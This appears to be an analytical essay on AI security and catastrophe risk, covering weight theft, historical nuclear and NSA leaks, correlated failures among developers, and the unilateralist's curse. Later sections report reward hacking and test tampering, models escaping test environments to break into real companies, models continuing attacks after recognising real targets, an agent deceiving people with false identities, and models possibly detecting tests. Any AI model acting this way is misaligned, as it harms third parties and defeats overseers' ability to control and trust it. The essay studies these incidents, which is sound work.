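Treating the chance of a breach as fixed is too optimistic. Kunreuther and Heal acknowledge that terrorists may respond to security measures, and thieves may do the same. If one developer improves its defences, a thief who wants a shared insight can steal it from a weaker rival, and the developer has gained almost nothing. A thief who wants weights may also move on, but the careful developer still protects its own model. Developers should therefore have a more robust incentive to protect weights than to protect shared insights.

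L also excludes the harm to everyone else, so even a developer with no rivals would spend too little on protection, and careless rivals make this shortfall larger.

### Exposure that grows with organisations and with staff

The weakest-link argument seems to favour merging developers. Forethought adds that a single Western project would have more money to spend on security than any of the separate projects, and would probably get the government's best protection.

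But a merger reduces only the number of separate networks and security teams. Attackers can also get in through employees and buildings, so a merged project that grew much larger than the original projects combined could be easier to break into than they were.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of exposure combine. Suppose each organisation adds 0.05 to the hazard, the yearly rate of leaks given that none has happened yet, and each employee adds 0.00002. If the total hazard is h, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − e^(−h).

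| Arrangement | Hazard from organisations | Hazard from staff | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project of 10,000 people | 0.05 | 0.20 | 22% |
| Five projects of 2,000 people | 0.25 | 0.20 | 36% |
| One project of 10,000, attacked twice as hard | 0.10 | 0.40 | 39% |
| One project of 20,000 people | 0.05 | 0.40 | 36% |

On these numbers, the merger helps unless it makes attacks at least 1.8 times as dangerous or doubles the total staff. Nobody has measured the two hazards, and the result depends heavily on their ratio. Merging organisations helps a lot if most leaks come through poorly defended networks, but only a little if most come through people, as the experts on algorithmic insights suggested.

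The example also assumes that every leak is equally damaging. A thief who got into the merged project might find everything that five developers had known separately, so leaks could be less frequent but each do more damage.

A merged project might also be attacked before its defences were ready. Forethought thinks a merger would make the weights harder to steal but more attractive to attackers, and that it is unclear which effect would matter more. It is more confident that a merger would stop less capable thieves than that it would stop China, which has more skill than most and more reason to try.

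### Objections to Forethought's argument

In the online discussion of Forethought's note, one reader objected that several projects could not be nearly as secure as one, because together they would be only as secure as the weakest. More equally capable projects would also mean more people who could talk carelessly or spy.

One of the researchers agreed, though with less certainty than the reader, that a single project would probably be more secure. But several projects only need to be secure enough for the danger involved, and the researcher expected that the American government could bring two to five projects up to SL4, and maybe SL5.

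A common security standard is a good answer in principle. If it cut the hazard per organisation in the example from 0.05 to 0.01, five projects would have the same 22% chance of a leak as the single project had before. The single project would also improve, but only to 19%. A standard directly addresses the weakest link because it improves security most at the worst developer.

The answer looks weaker than it did in 2024. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still at or below SL3, and a government would have to do a great deal to move even those two up a level. An American standard would also not bind Chinese developers, which have some of the same insights. The answer is more convincing for the weights of a few American models than for insights that a dozen or more developers share.

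The researcher also doubted that one project would employ fewer people, since a government that merged the developers would probably be trying to beat China and would spend heavily. Another reader argued that, with the same total resources, a merger leaves one set of software to check instead of three. The researcher replied with an example in which a government replaces three laboratories of 100 staff each with one project of 1,000. The disagreement is about whether a merger would cause the extra hiring. If the government would have spent heavily anyway, the separate companies would have grown too, and the merger would not be the cause of the larger staff.

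Another objection was that Forethought should compare projects at the same level of ability rather than at the same date. A merged project might build a dangerous model sooner, but a model of given ability is worth the same to a thief whoever builds it, and the merged project would guard it better. The reply was that a merger would convince China that the United States was fully committed, so China would try harder to steal even an equally capable model. That is plausible, but the effect would be small if China's intelligence services already treat American models as a top priority.

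### How leaks add developers and shorten leads

So far the number of developers has been fixed, but leaks can increase it. An organisation with enough chips and engineers can continue training a rival's leaked weights and use the rival's insights to build better models of its own. It then has valuable secrets too, which can leak through its own staff and networks. In the invented example, a sixth project of 2,000 people would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 36% to 42%.

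AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, is much more likely to end in disaster if more than a small number of well-resourced actors can build it. It suggests heavy investment in secrecy and information security as one way to keep that number down.

Leaks alone probably increase the number of developers slowly. Each project in the example has a hazard of 0.09 a year, so even if every leak produced a new developer, the number of developers would take nearly eight years to double. Most leaks would produce none, because few recipients have the chips to use what they get, and many of those that do are already developers. Growth in computing capacity probably adds capable developers much faster.

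Leaks do more to narrow the gap between developers than to increase their number. The six Chinese companies that American agencies accuse of distillation were already training models, and if the agencies are right, copying helped them stay close to the frontier. As rivals get closer, their secrets become more nearly equivalent, which makes the weakest-link problem worse even if the number of developers stays the same.

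The possibility of theft also shortens a developer's expected lead. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead and has a 36% chance of a theft that would cut its lead to two months. Its expected lead is about eight months. Forethought argues that a country with a smaller lead has more reason to race, and racing leaves less time for security. More leaks could follow, which would shorten the lead again.

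The loop can break in two places. A developer that doesn't know about a theft won't speed up because of it, since its response depends on how large it thinks its lead is. Forethought also points out that if stealing the weights were very easy, the United States would have less reason to race, because it could not keep what it won. Forethought still thinks that better protection would probably reduce racing, though it calls this a complicated empirical question. Very easy theft would also be a bad way to slow the race, because every other capable thief could steal the same models.

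## How well secrets were kept in nuclear weapons and state hacking tools

Nuclear weapons and government hacking tools are a hard test for the leakage argument, because states badly wanted to keep them secret and had the resources to do it. Some of these secrets belonged to a single guarded organisation, while others were shared by several.

### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, with British and Canadian help. Its bomb designers worked at Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a serious effort to limit leaks from an AI project would also require moving its staff somewhere isolated. Isolation did not prevent leaks at Los Alamos, where at least four people passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

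The best known Manhattan Project spy is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British mission. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans tested the following month, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, described the same bomb. Historians did not identify a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019, more than seventy years after he passed on design information, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

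These leaks came through the project's own staff, including Fuchs, whom an ally had sent. There was only one project, so no careless rival was to blame. This supports Forethought's point that exposure grows with the number of people as well as the number of organisations.

#### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the Americans tested theirs. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that spies together saved Soviet scientists about two years. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, judged that without intelligence the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did.

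For a long time the stolen information made little difference. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, couldn't tell his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested promising ideas in meetings and they did the research themselves, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) account of Holloway's research. Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the American project but saw no urgency, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, distrusted his own intelligence reports. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima, and then let Kurchatov have anything he asked for, according to The New York Review of Books.

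The time saved may also have been less than two years. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the Soviet Union had to build an industry to produce them in a country devastated by the war. If the plutonium was going to be late anyway, getting a design sooner would not have brought the test forward by much. The spies probably helped most by showing which approach worked, so that the Soviet project didn't have to pursue several at once. The American government made some of this information public in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, a history of its bomb project which disclosed that both uranium and plutonium had worked.

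### A bomb design without secrets

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two American centres for designing nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how much the secrets mattered. It asked young physicists to design a bomb as if they worked for a small country with no access to classified information. Analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever state would be next to get the bomb.

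The laboratory started the Nth Country Experiment with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, working half-time. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons. They could use only published literature, though laboratory staff would run calculations for them on request. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the laboratory kept the physicists apart from its weapons designers and let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a reaction as small as a raised eyebrow might have shown them they were on the right track.

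The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of effort, almost half of which went into documentation. They had chosen the harder of the two basic types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Nobody built the bomb, but the laboratory's experts concluded that it would have worked, with an explosion of about the same order as the one at Hiroshima. These details come from the National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified documents.

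The result is strong evidence that secrecy about the basic design could not keep the bomb from a determined state for long. It is weaker evidence that bombs were easy to make. The physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Los Alamos scientists had not known, and they could draw on twenty years of published research on explosives and reactors. They were also unusually able. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the laboratory's James Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

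Most importantly, the experiment left out fabrication and producing fissile material. Three people had produced the design, but the laboratory estimated that the plants to make the plutonium would cost $60 million, plus $10 million a year, and need several hundred staff.

### Why a blueprint is not enough

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that much of the knowledge a bomb programme needs cannot be written down. They call this tacit knowledge and compare it to knowing how to ride a bicycle. Anyone can get explicit knowledge from documents, but tacit knowledge has to come from people who already have it or be acquired again by trial and error.

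MacKenzie and Spinardi's longest account of the evidence is a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of Los Alamos, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had around 3,000 technical staff, most of them needed for practical problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Nth Country Experiment is consistent with this history. Its three young physicists repeated the theoretical work, about which Oppenheimer had been roughly right, but the experiment excluded the practical work that needed thousands of people.

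MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even their best computer programs could not replace judgment, which they had learned by working beside experienced colleagues and watching tests. Dennis estimates in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that about 50 Americans had that level of skill at the height of the Cold War, and that each took around ten years to train. When Livermore opened in 1952, it had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two bombs failed.

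The history of other countries' programmes points the same way.

| Country | Approximate start | First test | Years | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? | Had staff who had worked on an earlier bomb design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | no | no |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | yes | no |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | yes | yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | no | no |
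| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | no | no |

Every later nuclear weapons programme took longer than the first, American one. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. Britain still took five years, as long as France, which had no design to copy. Iraq had money, computers and a good deal of imported equipment, but it still had no bomb in 1991 after some fifteen years of work, although an Israeli air raid on its reactor had set it back.

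These comparisons don't isolate the effect of know-how. The Manhattan Project had the wartime resources of the world's richest country, and any programme with less money would probably have been slower whatever its staff knew. Every country in the table also had to produce its own fissile material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The weapons designers also had a reason to stress the importance of judgment, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered.

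Tacit knowledge can become explicit or be built into equipment. *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"* (2008) argues that there is no permanent sharp line between tacit and explicit knowledge, so controlling only one of them would not stop the spread of weapons. Dennis gives an example from biology. Copying DNA in the laboratory once required a technician with "golden hands", until manufacturers built the skill into a machine that anyone could buy. Even so, Dennis seems broadly right to conclude that a lack of know-how makes a nuclear weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to failure, but doesn't stop a state with time and money.

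### The Khan network

Centrifuges are the machines that most countries now use to enrich uranium. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were developing them through a consortium called Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch subcontractor, where he helped translate German documents about the machines. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, and he knew which companies supplied the parts.

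This is close to a pure weakest-link case. The German designs leaked through a Dutch company, and better security in Germany would not have prevented it.

The leak also led to further leaks. Pakistan built a centrifuge plant and then a bomb, and from the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The trade became public after American and allied agencies intercepted a shipment of parts bound for Libya in 2003. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

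How much the customers gained depended on their own skills. Khan had apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. Iran had more engineers and eventually built thousands of centrifuges based on the designs, though it didn't announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006, almost twenty years after its first purchases. According to press reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks this barely sped up Pakistan's own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one.

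The centrifuge designs probably mattered more than the blueprints, because the main obstacle was obtaining fissile material and the designs offered a way to produce it.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By the end of that decade there were between five and eight, depending on whether one counts Israel, India and South Africa. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them.

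Kennedy wanted to avert the danger he described, so his warning should not be judged as a neutral forecast. It may have helped prevent that danger by encouraging governments to negotiate. Still, many experts at the time worried that nuclear weapons would spread rapidly, and the number of nuclear states has grown much more slowly than they feared.

The scarcity of fissile material is a large part of the explanation. The National Security Archive still calls it the most significant barrier to building nuclear weapons. Producing the material takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, so other governments get years of warning and a chance to intervene.

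But for some countries, the decision not to build a bomb mattered more than the scarcity of fissile material or any other difficulty in building one. Japan and Germany have the industry and expertise to make fissile material, and both could probably have built weapons decades ago. They rely instead on American protection, and they have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and under which nearly every other country has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Sweden gave up its weapons programme in the 1960s. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon theirs, and its pressure was effective because both depended on it for their defence.

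Secrecy looks like the weakest of the explanations when it comes to bomb designs. Spies obtained the first design before anyone had tested it, and three newcomers produced another from library books. Secrecy about enrichment was more useful. Without access to the Urenco designs, Khan would have had less to sell, and Pakistan would probably have needed much longer to enrich uranium. Secrecy also gave the other measures time to work, and a delay of a few years can be valuable if governments use it to negotiate.

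### The NSA tools published in 2017

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American government's main electronic spying agency. It breaks into computers using software that exploits flaws unknown to the manufacturer. Such a tool is useful only while it is secret, because the manufacturer can fix the flaw once it finds out. The NSA reportedly kept one flaw in Microsoft's Windows to itself for more than five years.

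In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering stolen NSA hacking tools for sale. By then the agency apparently knew that it had lost control of them, and it warned Microsoft about a Windows flaw that one of the tools exploited. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools.

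Hackers used the tool within weeks. On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began spreading, locking files for ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion, and the British health department put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million.

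NotPetya followed on 27 June. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. The attack targeted Ukraine but spread to multinational companies and destroyed data on their computers. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

The damage had other causes besides the leak. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry struck, but most victims had not installed it. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, so it could reach computers that had the patch. The $10 billion is therefore an upper limit on what the stolen tools contributed to the NotPetya attack, because its makers would have done some harm without them.

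In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group had probably observed an NSA attack and reconstructed the tools. If so, the agency revealed some of its methods by using them. This may be more relevant to AI than the Shadow Brokers leak, because selling a model similarly exposes it to distillation by rivals.

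The NSA specialises in breaking into other people's computers, yet it lost some of its most valuable secrets. That makes it hard to assume that government help will keep AI projects secure, whether there is one project or several. But this was one failure, and nobody outside the agency knows how many secrets it has kept, so it does not show that such protection usually fails.

### What carries over to AI

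Model weights are more like hacking tools than a bomb design, because a thief can use a copy without learning the skills needed to make it. Soviet engineers spent four years turning stolen plans into a bomb, but someone who steals a finished model faces no comparable delay.

Stolen weights are worse than stolen hacking tools in one respect, because no repair makes a stolen model stop working. Microsoft could repair the flaw that the NSA tool exploited, which protected every computer that received the repair. With a stolen model, defenders can only prepare for particular uses, for example by fixing the software flaws it might find. Weights are harder to steal than a small program because they are larger, but their size is not a complete defence. American prosecutors alleged in 2016 that an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, had taken home as much as 50 terabytes of data over about two decades.

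The hacking tools did far more visible harm after publication than while a few states were secretly using them. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues similarly that a rival superpower stealing an AI model's weights is a concern, but that public release of a model that could help to make weapons of mass destruction may be much worse, because terrorists could then use it too. On this view, the number of developers matters partly because any one of them could release or leak such a model, and the others could not reverse it.

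Algorithmic insights are closer to nuclear know-how. A rival that learns of a new training method still has to make it work at scale, and some of the judgment this takes comes only from running large experiments. But the need for know-how probably delays AI developers less than it delayed bomb programmes. AI researchers can put much of their skill into code, which others can copy. They also change employers freely, while few countries managed to recruit another country's bomb designers. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model about four months after OpenAI did, compared with the 49 months between the first American and Soviet bombs. Know-how is probably a bigger obstacle for a newcomer with no experienced staff, or for a country that foreign researchers are unwilling to move to.

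In both nuclear weapons and AI, knowing that something is possible helps others to build it. Stalin began his crash programme only after Hiroshima, and AI developers routinely announce their successes because they have products to sell.

In AI, the counterpart of fissile material is computing power. It is expensive, a few suppliers control the most advanced chips, and Liang Wenfeng's complaint about the chip shortage suggests that limited access holds developers back. If the comparison holds, chip-making secrets resemble the centrifuge designs that Khan took, and may deserve as much protection as secrets about models.

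A shortage of chips is a less stable barrier than a shortage of fissile material. Factories make millions of chips for ordinary commercial use, and the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast as the computation needed for a given level of AI performance. If better methods keep halving that computation every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about an eighth as much in two years. A chip shortage could therefore hold back developers who want to match the frontier for as long as the frontier keeps moving, but it will not keep them below any fixed level of danger for long. It also does little to stop someone who has stolen a finished model and only needs to run it.

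## The chance that some developer builds a misaligned system

A misaligned system could do harm no matter who runs it, whereas a stolen model is dangerous mainly because of who holds it. Only one developer has to build a misaligned system for that harm to be possible. If ten developers each have a 5% risk of building one, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, assuming the risks are independent, which they probably aren't.

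### Failures with a shared cause

Reliability engineers face the same problem when they install spare equipment. A power station may have two cooling pumps so that one can take over if the other breaks, but the spare is useless if their shared power supply fails. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), which studies software in control systems, explains that a common-cause failure needs both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, meaning something that exposes several components to that cause.

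The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of each component's failure probability that comes from causes it shares with the others, as ReliaSoft's *The Parametric Models for Common Cause Failure Analysis* explains. The model assumes that when a common cause occurs, every component fails.

Applied to N developers, each with a total risk p, the model has a shared cause that strikes with probability βp and brings down all of them. Each developer can also fail for reasons of its own, with probability (1 − β)p. The chance of at least one failure is then

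1 − (1 − βp)(1 − (1 − β)p)^N

Suppose that half of each developer's 5% risk comes from a cause common to all ten developers. That cause has a 2.5% chance of occurring, and each developer has a separate 2.5% chance of failing alone. The probability that none of these eleven events happens is 0.975^11, or about 76%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 24%, compared with about 40% if the risks were fully independent.

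| Share of each developer's risk that is common (β) | At least one of ten fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 10% | 37% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 24% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

In every row, an average of about 0.5 of the ten developers fail. A higher β only groups the failures into fewer, larger disasters.

Whether that is good news depends on how much harm a single failure does. Zio (2025), who teaches risk analysis to engineers, warns that ignoring dependent failures leads to a "gross underestimation of risk". The warning holds for the two pumps because the station is in trouble only if both fail. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a disaster, assuming independence overstates the risk instead. But if the other developers' systems could restrain a single misaligned one, the right-hand column matters more and Zio's warning applies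 to AI too.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared flaw affects every developer, when it might affect only some. Suppose that the ten developers used two quite different families of methods, five developers to each, and that each family had its own 2.5% chance of a shared flaw. This variety would slightly raise the chance of at least one failure, to 26%, but would cut the chance that all ten fail from 2.5% to less than 0.1%.

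### What developers have in common

Nobody has measured β for AI developers, but there are signs that it isn't small. Most developers now train their models with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can score automatically. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the tests that check its work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about misaligned AI, describes such cheating as common among modern AI agents, sometimes against explicit instructions. By the definition used here, reward hacking is a small-scale form of misalignment, since the developer wanted the task done and the model pursued the score.

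Gray Swan, a start-up that also tests models for developers, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. All 20 models tested cheated, and the best did so in 0.8% of runs. A fault this common probably comes more from how developers generally train models than from one company's mistake.

Distillation could be another shared cause, because training on a rival model's answers may pass on any faults that show in them, along with the model's skills. American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling a few American models, so an unnoticed flaw in one of those models could have reached several developers. How often this happens is unknown. Each developer also trains the distilled model further, which could remove an inherited fault or add new ones.

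If every developer relies on the same technique to detect misalignment, a system that evades it at one company may also evade it at the others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names two dominant approaches, interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) and monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Its reviewers doubted both, arguing that "detection is not prevention".

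Safeguards against misuse also have a mix of shared and separate weaknesses. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, tested seven models from American and Chinese developers. The models' safety varied a good deal, but all were vulnerable to deliberate attempts to defeat their protections.

### How much developers differ

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most recent broad comparison of safety practice. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). Meta was fourth. xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), and Mistral came last.

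Some of the differences behind these grades are basic. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and they urged DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai to publish full safety frameworks. No developer, including the leaders, got more than a C− on preventing catastrophe from very advanced AI.

Developers earn higher grades for transparency and good governance, so the grades are not estimates of p. A secretive developer could in principle build a well-behaved model. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and averaging seven experts' opinions does not remove a view that most of them share. Still, a developer with no real safety team is probably less likely to notice a misaligned system than one that tests for it regularly.

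Gray Swan's results come closer to measuring how models behave. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). Google's later Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8%. The gap between the two Google models is nearly as wide as the gap between the best and worst developers, so knowing who developed a particular model is a poor guide to how it will behave.

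The spread also suggests that reward hacking is a shared problem that developers can reduce by their own efforts, which would make β lower than the similarity of their methods implies. However, a low rate of cheating could partly reflect that models may recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this possibility makes its alignment results for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, less conclusive.

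### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from four developers entered the computer systems of real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The tests were meant to show how dangerous the models could be, so the developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

OpenAI disclosed the best-known case on 21 July. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) recounts how the company's models got out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing (KQED). Nobody had left a way out open or asked the models to attack an outside company, so this is fairly strong evidence of misalignment. OpenAI concluded that it needed to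 strengthen its models' alignment as well as its monitoring.

Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. It reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The test environment, run by a contractor called Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told in their instructions that it was not.

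Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That seems fair as an account of how the intrusions began. The models had orders to break into a fictional target, and their written reasoning mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. It is less convincing for what happened next, because the three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

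- Opus 4.7, the oldest, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded on weak evidence that it was in a simulation and carried on.
- An internal research model stopped once it had concluded that the target was real.

The misconfiguration gave all three models the same opportunity to misbehave, and their training affected how they responded. The newest model behaved best, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three cases from different tests.

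Meta's case began in the same way. Its model was instructed to hack a fictitious company and broke into a real one whose website used the same name, and Meta said Irregular had wrongly given the model internet access (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). The model attacked a company with the name it was given, so the incident is better evidence of a badly built test than of misalignment. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular, according to the software developer Simon Willison's weblog (Willison (2026)). OpenAI reported a separate incident involving Irregular on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery.

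One contractor therefore links all four developers. The mistaken internet connection was the root cause, and the problem spread because the developers shared that contractor. Irregular said it had "unintentionally" made the access available (CyberScoop). It has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Four developers that each ran their own tests might have shared fewer mistakes, though a specialist contractor may make fewer mistakes overall.

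The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access in its tests, so neither a breakout nor a misconfiguration explains what happened. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that an agent invented false identities to deceive maintainers of a software project, and at one point continued after recognising that it was on a real website. The models had received their developers' usual alignment training. AISI said that the attempts failed and that it found no resulting harm. Deceiving real people went well beyond what the testers had authorised, which makes this stronger evidence of misalignment than the Meta case.

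Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that describing agents as "going rogue" treats software like a person and hides the real issues. The objection has some force, since Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and in most of the incidents the agent seems to have used unacceptable means to carry out an assigned task. But a system that will do almost anything to complete its task could be very dangerous if it were more capable, whether or not it is called "rogue".

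The timing may have a simpler explanation than a common flaw. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) asks whether the leading developers have crossed the same capability threshold. A model that cannot hack a company won't do so in a badly configured test, and several developers' models gained that ability within months of one another.

The incidents are weak evidence of which developer is most likely to fail. They came from the four developers that rank highest in the safety index, which have some of the most capable models, run many tests and have published at least some of what went wrong. A developer that tested or published less would have fewer known incidents.

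### The unilateralist's curse

None of the developers in these incidents chose to attack anyone. One developer can also deliberately release a dangerous system after concluding that the release is safe.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one of several parties can take an action that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for the world, but each has to estimate the action's value, and the estimates contain random errors. If each party acts whenever its own estimate is positive, the most optimistic party decides for everyone. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as the number of parties grows, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them badly overestimates the action's value.

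Suppose the true value of releasing a model is −1, and each judge's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A judge goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 16%. With five independent judges, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. With ten, it is 82%.

The curse can arise even when nobody is selfish or careless, but commercial interest would make it worse. If each of the five judges overrated a release by 0.5 because they stood to profit from it, the 58% would rise to 84%.

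Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it. Their model fits the publication of weights well, because it matters little which developer publishes the weights of a dangerous system. It fits the building of a misaligned system less well, because each developer builds a different system, and one may be safe while another isn't.

Correlation changes this result as well. If all five judges relied on the same flawed safety test, they would either all be right or all be wrong. The chance of a bad release would fall from 58% to 16%, but if one happened, none of the judges would have objected to it.

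#### Ways to lift the curse

The parties can share their evidence and try to agree. If they can't communicate, each can set a higher bar, because its own view matters only if it is the most optimistic. In an example by Bostrom and colleagues, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each of two parties should act only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if it estimates more than 1. With the bar at 1, the chance that at least one of four judges releases the model worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. A release truly worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

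A majority vote works even better on these assumptions. The chance that at least three of five judges misjudge the model worth −1 is 3%. But a vote helps only if outvoted developers accept the result, and the developer most convinced that its release is safe has the most reason to reject it.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history casts doubt on their advice, because much progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as the main lesson and argues that unilateral action has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse was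 a useful correction.

The historical objection seems weaker for irreversible releases of dangerous technology than for dissent in general, because a society can ignore a mistaken pamphlet but can't recall published model weights. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent, since the most pessimistic party then decides. A rule that let any developer veto a release would therefore block some good ones.

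### What additional developers contribute to safety

Each extra developer adds risk, but it may also add safety research that nobody else would have done. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable way to align advanced systems. The chance that at least one finds it is 92%, compared with 40% for a single merged project. This calculation has the same weakness as the one for failures, because developers that pursue the same few ideas will tend to succeed or fail together. It also assumes that the merged project would try only one approach, although it could run several teams.

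Developers can test one another's models too. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused less often but made more errors.

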